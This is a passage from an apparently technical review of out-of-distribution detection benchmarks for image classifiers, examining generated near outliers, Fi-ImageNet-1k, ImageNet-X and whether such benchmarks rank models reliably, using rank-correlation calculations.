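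*The generation objective may have selected for detector errors.* EvG explicitly searches for images that a given detector accepts. The near-outlier loss contains no detector score, and both its semantic term and the filter's lower bound favour images that should be easier for an entropy detector. The filter's upper bound has the opposite effect, because it removes the images with the most disagreement, which are probably the easiest.

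On MNIST and CIFAR, the convolutional networks under test also share their designs with the ensemble that guided the generator, so quirks in those designs could make the near outliers harder for them. Vision Transformers lost 11 to 13 points on CIFAR-10 relative to CIFAR-100, slightly more than the convolutional networks lost. They should have had little trouble if those quirks were the only source of difficulty, so selection is unlikely to be the main reason for the low detection scores.

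### Calibration error on shifted images

The case for selection is much stronger on the shifted images. The CIFAR-10-C figure in the first table is an average over 15 corruptions, which makes it an easy comparison for a single learned change. But even on the worst corruption, ResNet-50's error was only 25.76%, about half its error on the shifted images.

Mukhoti and colleagues partly attribute the high error to minimising mutual information (MI), which encourages changes that make classifiers confident. The way the benchmark is generated therefore causes part of the failure it measures. In contrast, the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, such as blur and noise, follow fixed procedures that no classifier influenced.

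Low MI requires the classifiers to agree but not to be confident. But networks trained in the usual way tend to be confident, so confident agreement is probably the easiest kind for the generator to produce. Training a second generator without the MI term would show how much the term contributes.

The effect was smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the four Vision Transformers had calibration errors of 22.76% to 29.15% on the generated images, 6 to 8 points above each model's highest error on the standard shifted sets. On CIFAR-10, calibration errors on the generated images were 22 to 28 points higher than on the worst corruption. This difference is consistent with a selection effect, because the CIFAR-10 networks have the same designs as the guiding ensemble and the transformers don't. But the two experiments also use different datasets, so the shared designs may not be the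 reason.

The other causes may also contribute, since some shifted images probably no longer show their original class. A high calibration error on this benchmark is still a real failure, in that the networks were confident about strange images, but it is poor evidence of how large the error would be under an unoptimised change of lighting or camera.

### Fi-ImageNet-1k: outliers from inside ImageNet

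Real photographs can be at least as hard for a detector as generated images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found outliers in the ImageNet validation set, which researchers normally use as the in-distribution data. The original labellers had mistakenly given each of these images one of the 1,000 classes. For example, they labelled a tayra (a South American relative of the weasel) "weasel", a black-footed cat "lynx", and a cloudy sky "wool".

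The set grew out of ReImageNet, an earlier project in which people relabelled all 50,000 validation images. They left 2,597 without a class, marking 474 as "no ImageNet-1k class" and the rest as "uncertain". Rozumnyi and colleagues then checked each one:

1. Two trained annotators judged the image independently. They could consult a description by the language model GPT-5.4, reverse image search, the original label, the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranked closest, and the classes that people often confuse with the original one.
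2. If the two agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them. The image received a verdict only if all three reached a consensus.

An image counted as an outlier only if it had a specific label outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes and contained no object from any of them. Only 655 images passed. Another 962 contained an object from an ImageNet class, and the annotators couldn't decide on the remaining 980. Of the 474 images that the earlier project had placed outside ImageNet, 197 contained an ImageNet object. Generated benchmarks may have similar errors, because most of their images haven't been checked this way.

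The table compares the set with older ones on a single network, EVA02-L, a large pre-trained Vision Transformer. Each figure is the best result from 21 detectors for that set and measure. The last two columns use samples from the NINCO paper, with images containing ImageNet classes removed. IN1k-OOD is an older set of 50,000 images.

| Test set | FPR95 | AUROC | FPR95, cleaned sample | AUROC, cleaned sample |
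|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% | – | – |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0% | 95.8% | 12.3% | 96.8% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 96.2% | – | – |
| Textures | 21.2% | 94.1% | 9.7% | 98.3% |
| Species | 40.2% | 88.4% | 15.1% | 97.4% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 83.3% | 35.7% | 91.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% | – | – |

Most of Species' difficulty disappears after cleaning, which supports the suspicion that its low scores in the 2023 comparison came largely from contamination. Fi-ImageNet-1k is harder than every cleaned set on both measures. It has only 655 images, so its FPR95 has a margin of error of just under four points, but this is far smaller than the gap to the other sets.

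Rozumnyi and colleagues describe the set as 3.8 times as challenging as NINCO, based on figures of 65.0% and 16.9%. The ratio depends on the network, and for ResNet-50 it is 1.4 (80.2% to 59.4%) because ResNet-50 already does poorly on NINCO. The comparison also depends on the measure. Before cleaning, IN1k-OOD has a slightly lower AUROC than Fi-ImageNet-1k, but its FPR95 is 17 points better.

The lowest FPR95 of any combination of model and detector on the set was 51.2%, from SigLIP2-g, a model similar to CLIP, with the NegLabel method. NegLabel's usual list of words outside the ImageNet classes gave 68.9%. Most of the improvement came from asking GPT-5.4 for 20 easily confused neighbours of each class, such as other breeds or similar tools. The best result among classifiers trained on ImageNet was 64.4%.

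When the researchers gave SigLIP2-g the correct names of the outliers in the set, FPR95 fell to 6.0%. The model can therefore tell most of the images apart from ImageNet classes when it has the right names, so the images are not hopelessly ambiguous. This method isn't a usable detector, because nobody has such a list in advance. The same test could not be run on a scrambled arrangement of dog patches, which has no correct name.

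Of the four causes, subtlety explains Fi-ImageNet-1k best. The annotators marked 358 of the 655 images as close siblings of the originally labelled class. Generator artefacts can't contribute, and the careful checks should have kept contamination low. There is some selection, because every image had already fooled a human labeller, but detectors' mistakes didn't determine which images entered the set.

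However, these images come from the same collection process as the training data, so they are outliers by class but not strictly by distribution. The ImageNet training set probably contains similar labelling mistakes, and a network may have learned from tayras labelled "weasel". If so, the network was trained to accept tayras, and part of the high FPR95 reflects errors in the training labels rather than a weakness in the detector.

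Neither group tested the same detectors on both Fi-ImageNet-1k and the generated near outliers, and the published scores come from different networks, so we can't tell which benchmark is harder. The results on the Fi-ImageNet-1k photographs do show that a benchmark can be far from saturated without using generated images.

### ImageNet-X: splitting sibling classes

Fi-ImageNet-1k took a great deal of checking for 655 images. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) got close outliers more easily by treating half of ImageNet's classes as unknown. Their benchmark, ImageNet-X, groups the 1,000 classes by their parent in WordNet, which gives 558 groups, then splits each group in two and balances the halves. This leaves 500 in-distribution classes and 500 outlier classes, with 25,000 images on each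 side. For example, the dalmatian is in-distribution and the Great Pyrenees is an outlier. Both sides come from the same collection, so a detector gets little help from differences in style.

All nine CLIP-based detectors scored much lower on ImageNet-X than on a standard mixture of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Their AUROCs were between 67.42% and 80.95% on ImageNet-X and between 90.35% and 94.83% on the mixture. The in-distribution classes also differ between the two tests, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the outliers.

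ImageNet-X is not clearly harder than older difficult datasets. Eight of the nine detectors scored higher on it than on a combination of NINCO and the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The in-distribution classes again differ between the two, and contamination lowers the scores on that hard half.

The split also doesn't give every outlier class a similar in-distribution class. With 1,000 classes in 558 groups, at least 116 groups must contain only one class, which then has no counterpart from its group on the other side of the split. Because the split uses only the labels, a photograph labelled with an outlier class can still show an in-distribution object in the background.

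Noda and colleagues also built a test from satellite photographs of 62 types of building and land use, with half of the types as outliers. The nine detectors scored between 51.37% and 56.44%, about as close to guessing as the convolutional networks came on near OoD CIFAR-100. The reason is probably more basic in this case. The underlying models classified at most about 40% of the in-distribution photographs correctly, and a model that can hardly distinguish the known types is unlikely to detect a new one.

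## Whether generated benchmarks rank models reliably

Mukhoti and colleagues accept that their near outliers may not look like real objects, but argue that the images can still be used to rank models by how well they detect outliers. They conclude that researchers might not need a separate outlier dataset.

### The argument from matching ranks

The argument has two premises:

1. Performance on the standard hand-chosen sets indicates how well a model would detect outliers in real use.
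2. Models rank in the same order on the generated near outliers as on the standard sets.

If both are true, results on the generated images also indicate real-world performance. The generator uses no outlier dataset, so one could estimate how well a model detects outliers "just from the training set".

In the 2023 version, Mukhoti and colleagues suggest using the method on new training sets that have no standard outliers. Nobody can check the second premise on those sets, because the check requires such outliers. The conclusion therefore also depends on an unstated assumption that the agreement found on MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet carries over to other training sets.

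The paper supports the second premise by describing the order as "broadly" consistent and plotting the ImageNet results. It gives no measure of agreement, but its tables contain enough data to calculate one.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation compares the positions of $n$ models in two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two positions, then

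$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average for random orders. The table gives the AUROCs of six ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, with their ranks in brackets.

| Ensemble of five networks | Near OoD CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 87.07% (1) | 91.31% (3) | 96.12% (5) |
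| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 86.54% (2) | 91.78% (1) | 96.59% (3) |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.67% (3) | 91.42% (2) | 97.52% (1) |
| ResNet-110 | 85.55% (4) | 91.30% (4) | 96.75% (2) |
| ResNet-50 | 84.66% (5) | 90.89% (5) | 96.24% (4) |
| VGG-16 | 81.07% (6) | 89.16% (6) | 91.26% (6) |

Between near OoD and CIFAR-100, Inception moves two places in the ranking, Wide-ResNet and DenseNet move one each, and the other models keep the same rank. The squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the Spearman correlation is $\rho = 1 - 36/210 = 0.83$. For SVHN they add up to 26, which gives 0.26.

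The next table repeats the calculation for other groups of classifiers. Its last column replaces the near outliers with a much simpler measure, the ordinary classification accuracy of a single network of each design. The scores are softmax entropy for Vision Transformers and predictive entropy for ensembles.

| Classifiers | Hand-chosen set | Correlation with near OoD | Correlation with accuracy |
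|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Vision Transformers, ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 ensembles, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 6 ensembles, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 6 ensembles, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 6 ensembles, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 4 Vision Transformers, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 Vision Transformers, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

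The second premise holds well for the CIFAR-100 ensembles, where near outliers predict the standard rankings much better than accuracy does. In the other five rows, accuracy predicts them at least as well. This makes the perfect match on ImageNet less impressive. The transformers rank in the same order by classification accuracy as by outlier detection on both sets, so a benchmark that measured only general model quality would have produced the same match.

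### Small samples and small gaps

Four models can be ranked in 24 possible orders, so a random order has a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly and a 1 in 6 chance of reaching a rank correlation of 0.80 or more. With six models, a random order reaches 0.83 about 3% of the time and 0.26 about a third of the time.

Tiny differences in AUROC can also change the correlation a lot. On CIFAR-100, the Inception ensemble is ahead of the ResNet-110 ensemble by 0.01 points, and if they swapped places, the correlation would fall from 0.83 to 0.66.

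The correlation of zero for transformers on CIFAR-10 is just as fragile. ViT-B-32 is ahead of ViT-L-32 by 0.08 points on the near outliers, less than the reported margin of error for either, and swapping them would raise the correlation to 0.40. The correlation is 0.80 if Mahalanobis distance replaces softmax entropy as the detector score, or if softmax entropy is kept but the area under the precision-recall curve replaces AUROC. So neither this zero nor the perfect match on ImageNet is good evidence of whether the benchmark works.

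Comparing against more test sets doesn't settle whether the rankings are reliable. In the 2023 version, the four ImageNet transformers under softmax entropy still rank in exactly the same order as on ImageNet-O, but the correlation is 0.80 with Textures and Species and 0.40 with OpenImage-O.

Pooling all the classifiers gives a larger sample but makes agreement look better than it is. For the ten single networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between near OoD and CIFAR-100 is 0.82, but it is 0.43 among the six convolutional networks and zero among the four transformers. The high overall figure comes mostly from the transformers beating every convolutional network on both sets. A benchmark that separated the two families but ordered the networks within each at random would average a correlation of 0.73. The same pooling gives 0.98 for CIFAR-100, where the agreement within each family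 is also high.

### Ranking classifiers or ranking detectors

These correlations all compare classifiers under one detector score, but researchers who develop detectors usually need to compare several scores on the same classifier.

The 2023 ImageNet rankings look highly reliable. Mukhoti and colleagues test five scores on each of four transformers and six on each of two convolutional networks. For each of these six classifiers, the scores rank in the same order on the near outliers as on each of the four hand-chosen sets, so all 24 comparisons match exactly.

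This is the best evidence for the second premise, but the choice of scores makes it a fairly easy test. Softmax confidence, softmax entropy, maximum logit and energy are simple functions of the same logits, and the ensemble, which always comes first, runs five networks instead of one. The four hand-chosen sets also rank these scores identically, which is unusual. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet tests with a ResNet-50, for example, softmax confidence did slightly better than energy on the near group (76.02% to 75.89%) but over four points worse on the far group.

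The CIFAR-10 results contradict the pattern. Softmax entropy has a higher AUROC than softmax confidence for all ten classifiers on CIFAR-100, but a lower one for all ten on the near outliers. Most of the gaps are a fraction of a point, but a reversal in every case is unlikely to be chance. Mahalanobis distance is the best of the three scores for all ten classifiers on CIFAR-100, but for only six on the near outliers. For ResNet-110, the best score is Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100 and softmax confidence on the near outliers.

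Changes to the classifier can also affect which detector looks best. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, found that small variations in a ResNet's design made detection results unstable. A convincing comparison of rankings would therefore need several versions of each network.

### Whether the standard sets indicate real performance

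The first premise conflicts with the paper's own introduction, where Mukhoti and colleagues object that the choice of standard datasets is "relatively arbitrary" and that nothing guarantees that results on them carry over to the real world. They later assume that the results do carry over, so that they can use the standard datasets to validate their own. They fairly point out in the 2023 version that most work on OoD detection makes the same assumption, but that doesn't make it true.

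One reason to doubt that generated benchmarks rank models reliably is that the standard datasets rank models differently from one another. For the six CIFAR-10 ensembles, the correlation between the CIFAR-100 and SVHN rankings is only 0.60, so no generated benchmark could match both exactly.

Rankings of out-of-distribution detectors vary more between datasets than rankings of classifiers do. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared softmax confidence, Mahalanobis distance and ODIN on 16 pairs of training and outlier datasets and found that none was inherently better than the others. Using simple artificial data, they showed that which method works best can depend on the structure of the two datasets.

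Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with many more detectors. Their ImageNet results include 19 detectors that work on an already trained ResNet-50. The correlation between the near and far groups is 0.42 across all 19, but it is positive only because four weak methods take the last four places in both groups. Among the other 15, the correlation is −0.17. ViM, for example, ranks third on the far group and fourteenth on the near group.

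*RankOOD* (2025) reports that, for networks trained on CIFAR-100, a multi-layer version of Mahalanobis distance reached 98.21% AUROC against MNIST digits, far ahead of five other detectors. Against CIFAR-10, it came last at 43.85%, which is worse than guessing. The rankings of the six detectors on the two datasets are almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

If hand-chosen sets rank detectors this differently, they can't all indicate performance in the same real-world setting. Each may still be informative about some setting, since one detector may have to handle handwritten digits in use and another unfamiliar animals. Contamination also makes some of the rankings less trustworthy. Premise 1 would be more plausible if it named a particular use and an uncontaminated test set that resembles it.

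### The dilemma of validation

The two premises also conflict with the purpose of a new benchmark. If the generated images always rank models as the standard sets do, they add no information about which model is better when a standard set is available. If the rankings differ, the second premise is false, and the standard sets no longer validate the new benchmark.

A defender can reply that the benchmark may be validated on one group of models and used on another. Once stronger models saturate the old test, a harder test that agreed with it on weaker models could replace it. This is reasonable, and it avoids the dilemma because the two tests only need to agree on models the old test can still tell apart.

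The CIFAR-10 results show why the reply needs more evidence. The four transformers are within 0.60 points of each other on CIFAR-100 but spread over 1.75 points on the near outliers. The reported margins of error also grow, from at most 0.03 points to as much as 0.28, so the wider spread doesn't make the ranking more certain. The leading models also rank differently on the two tests. ViT-L-16 beats ViT-B-16 by 0.37 points on CIFAR-100 but loses to it by 1.07 on the near outliers. Both gaps are larger than the margins of error, so the reversal isn't just noise between training runs.

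When the two tests disagree, neither can show which is right. Settling the question would require a third dataset, ideally of real photographs that are difficult, carefully checked and relevant to the intended use, but this is the outlier dataset that the method was meant to replace.

### Equal ranks do not give error rates

Two benchmarks can rank models identically and still give different estimates of how often those models fail. If two models score 90% and 80% on one benchmark and 60% and 55% on another, the rank correlation is 1, but someone deciding whether either model is safe to deploy would draw very different conclusions from the two benchmarks.

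The gap between scores on near outliers and on a hand-chosen dataset depends on the training set, so a correction measured for one training set can't be assumed to work for another. For the CIFAR-10 ensembles, AUROC is 4 to 8 points lower on near outliers than on CIFAR-100. For the CIFAR-100 ensembles, it is 19 to 26 points lower on near outliers than on CIFAR-10.

The claim that the method can "reliably estimate" detection performance is too strong if it means absolute performance. Users of a deployed detector need to know what share of outliers it misses at its fixed threshold. AUROC averages over all thresholds, and Mukhoti and colleagues don't report FPR95. In any case, that share depends on which outliers the detector encounters, and the training set contains no information about them.

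### Shared network designs

The CIFAR tests and the guiding ensemble share some convolutional designs, which could distort the ranking as well as the difficulty. One design may disagree with the rest more often than the others do. If its predictions on the selected images are unusually uncertain, an ensemble of that design will detect those images more easily and rise in the ranking.

Inception-v3 would fit this explanation. Its ensemble is first on the near outliers for CIFAR-10, but third on CIFAR-100 and fifth on SVHN. If we leave it out, the other five rank in the same order on near OoD as on CIFAR-100, and the correlation with SVHN rises from 0.26 to 0.70. But when trained on CIFAR-100, Inception-v3 is also first on both the near outliers for CIFAR-100 and real CIFAR-10 images, so it may just be good at detecting close outliers.

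Researchers could test this by rebuilding the benchmark six times, leaving a different design out of the guiding ensemble each time, and checking whether that design's rank changes. Yoon and colleagues observed that failures transfer poorly between detectors, which is another reason to run this check.

The ImageNet results suggest that agreement doesn't depend on the tested models sharing designs with the guiding ensemble. None of the models tested on ImageNet is in that ensemble, but the rankings agree at least as well as on CIFAR. Vision Transformers are also absent from the CIFAR ensemble, and their correlation between near OoD CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 is 0.80. Shared designs may still cause errors in the CIFAR rankings, but they can't explain all the agreement.

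### Evidence from outlier exposure

Outlier exposure, or training on example outliers, provides separate evidence about the images. Training a ResNet-50 on near OoD CIFAR-100 improved its AUROC on TinyImageNet more than training on CIFAR-10 or SVHN did. It also raised AUROC from 80.97% to 87.02% on SVHN and from 78.98% to 81.65% on CIFAR-10.

These gains show that the near outliers are useful for training, but not that testing on them ranks detectors correctly. Images that help all detectors equally in training could still favour one of them in a test.

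The comparison with CIFAR-10 and SVHN is also a little uneven. The near outliers come from a generator trained on 100 classes, while the other two sets have ten each, so greater variety may explain part of the advantage. Varied photographs can also work well. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, and it averaged 88.30% on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, eight points more than ordinary training with softmax confidence. The near outliers raised ResNet-50's average on the same two datasets by about four points. The networks differ, and TinyImageNet comes from the same collection as the 597 classes, so the results show only that generated images aren't clearly better.

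The same experiment contains some evidence about test validity that Mukhoti and colleagues don't discuss. They tested the classifiers trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10 outliers against the near outliers. For ResNet-50, AUROC was 56.38% without outlier training, 60.45% after training on SVHN and 62.60% after training on CIFAR-10. The three classifiers rank in the same order on TinyImageNet. The order is also the same for a Wide-ResNet, although its SVHN and CIFAR-10 scores on the near outliers are only 0.08 points apart.

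This comparison is closer to a benchmark's purpose because it covers ways of improving a detector, not just different networks. But three training methods can be ordered in only six ways. Ranking all six combinations of network and training method together gives a correlation of 0.66, because ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 ranks first on TinyImageNet and fourth on the near outliers.

### Choosing models with synthetic anomalies

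A later study tested the general idea more directly. Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, wanted to choose an anomaly detector for a product or species when only normal images were available. Their method, SWSA (Selection With Synthetic Anomalies), has four steps:

1. Split a small set of normal images into seed images and held-out images.
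2. Turn the seeds into synthetic anomalies. One technique, CutPaste, copies a random piece of an image onto another part of it. The other uses a pretrained diffusion model to combine the content of one normal image with the style of another.
3. Measure how well each candidate model separates the synthetic anomalies from the held-out images.
4. Choose the model with the highest AUROC.

The candidates were five ResNets and five Vision Transformers, all pretrained on ImageNet. Each scored an image by its distance in feature space to the three nearest normal images. The 329 tasks covered 200 bird species, 102 flower species and 27 kinds of industrial product. Fung and colleagues compared the models SWSA chose with those chosen using real anomalies, including on difficult tasks whose anomalies came from the other class or defect type that was hardest to detect. In seven of eight cases, SWSA chose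 the model that performed best on real anomalies.

The result supports the claim that synthetic images can help choose a model even if they don't show real objects. CutPaste images resemble Mukhoti and colleagues' near outliers in that both contain familiar pieces in the wrong places. Fung and colleagues also found that TinyImageNet images were too easy to detect to help choose between models, which supports using harder test images.

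But choosing the best of ten models is easier than ranking all ten. If one large network is best on most datasets, a method can choose correctly without measuring the differences between the rest. All the candidates also use the same detector score, so this part of the study doesn't show whether synthetic anomalies can rank different scores. And the diffusion images worked best on birds and flowers, so the right kind of synthetic anomaly seems to depend on the subject, which makes it harder to trust a single generator on a new training set.
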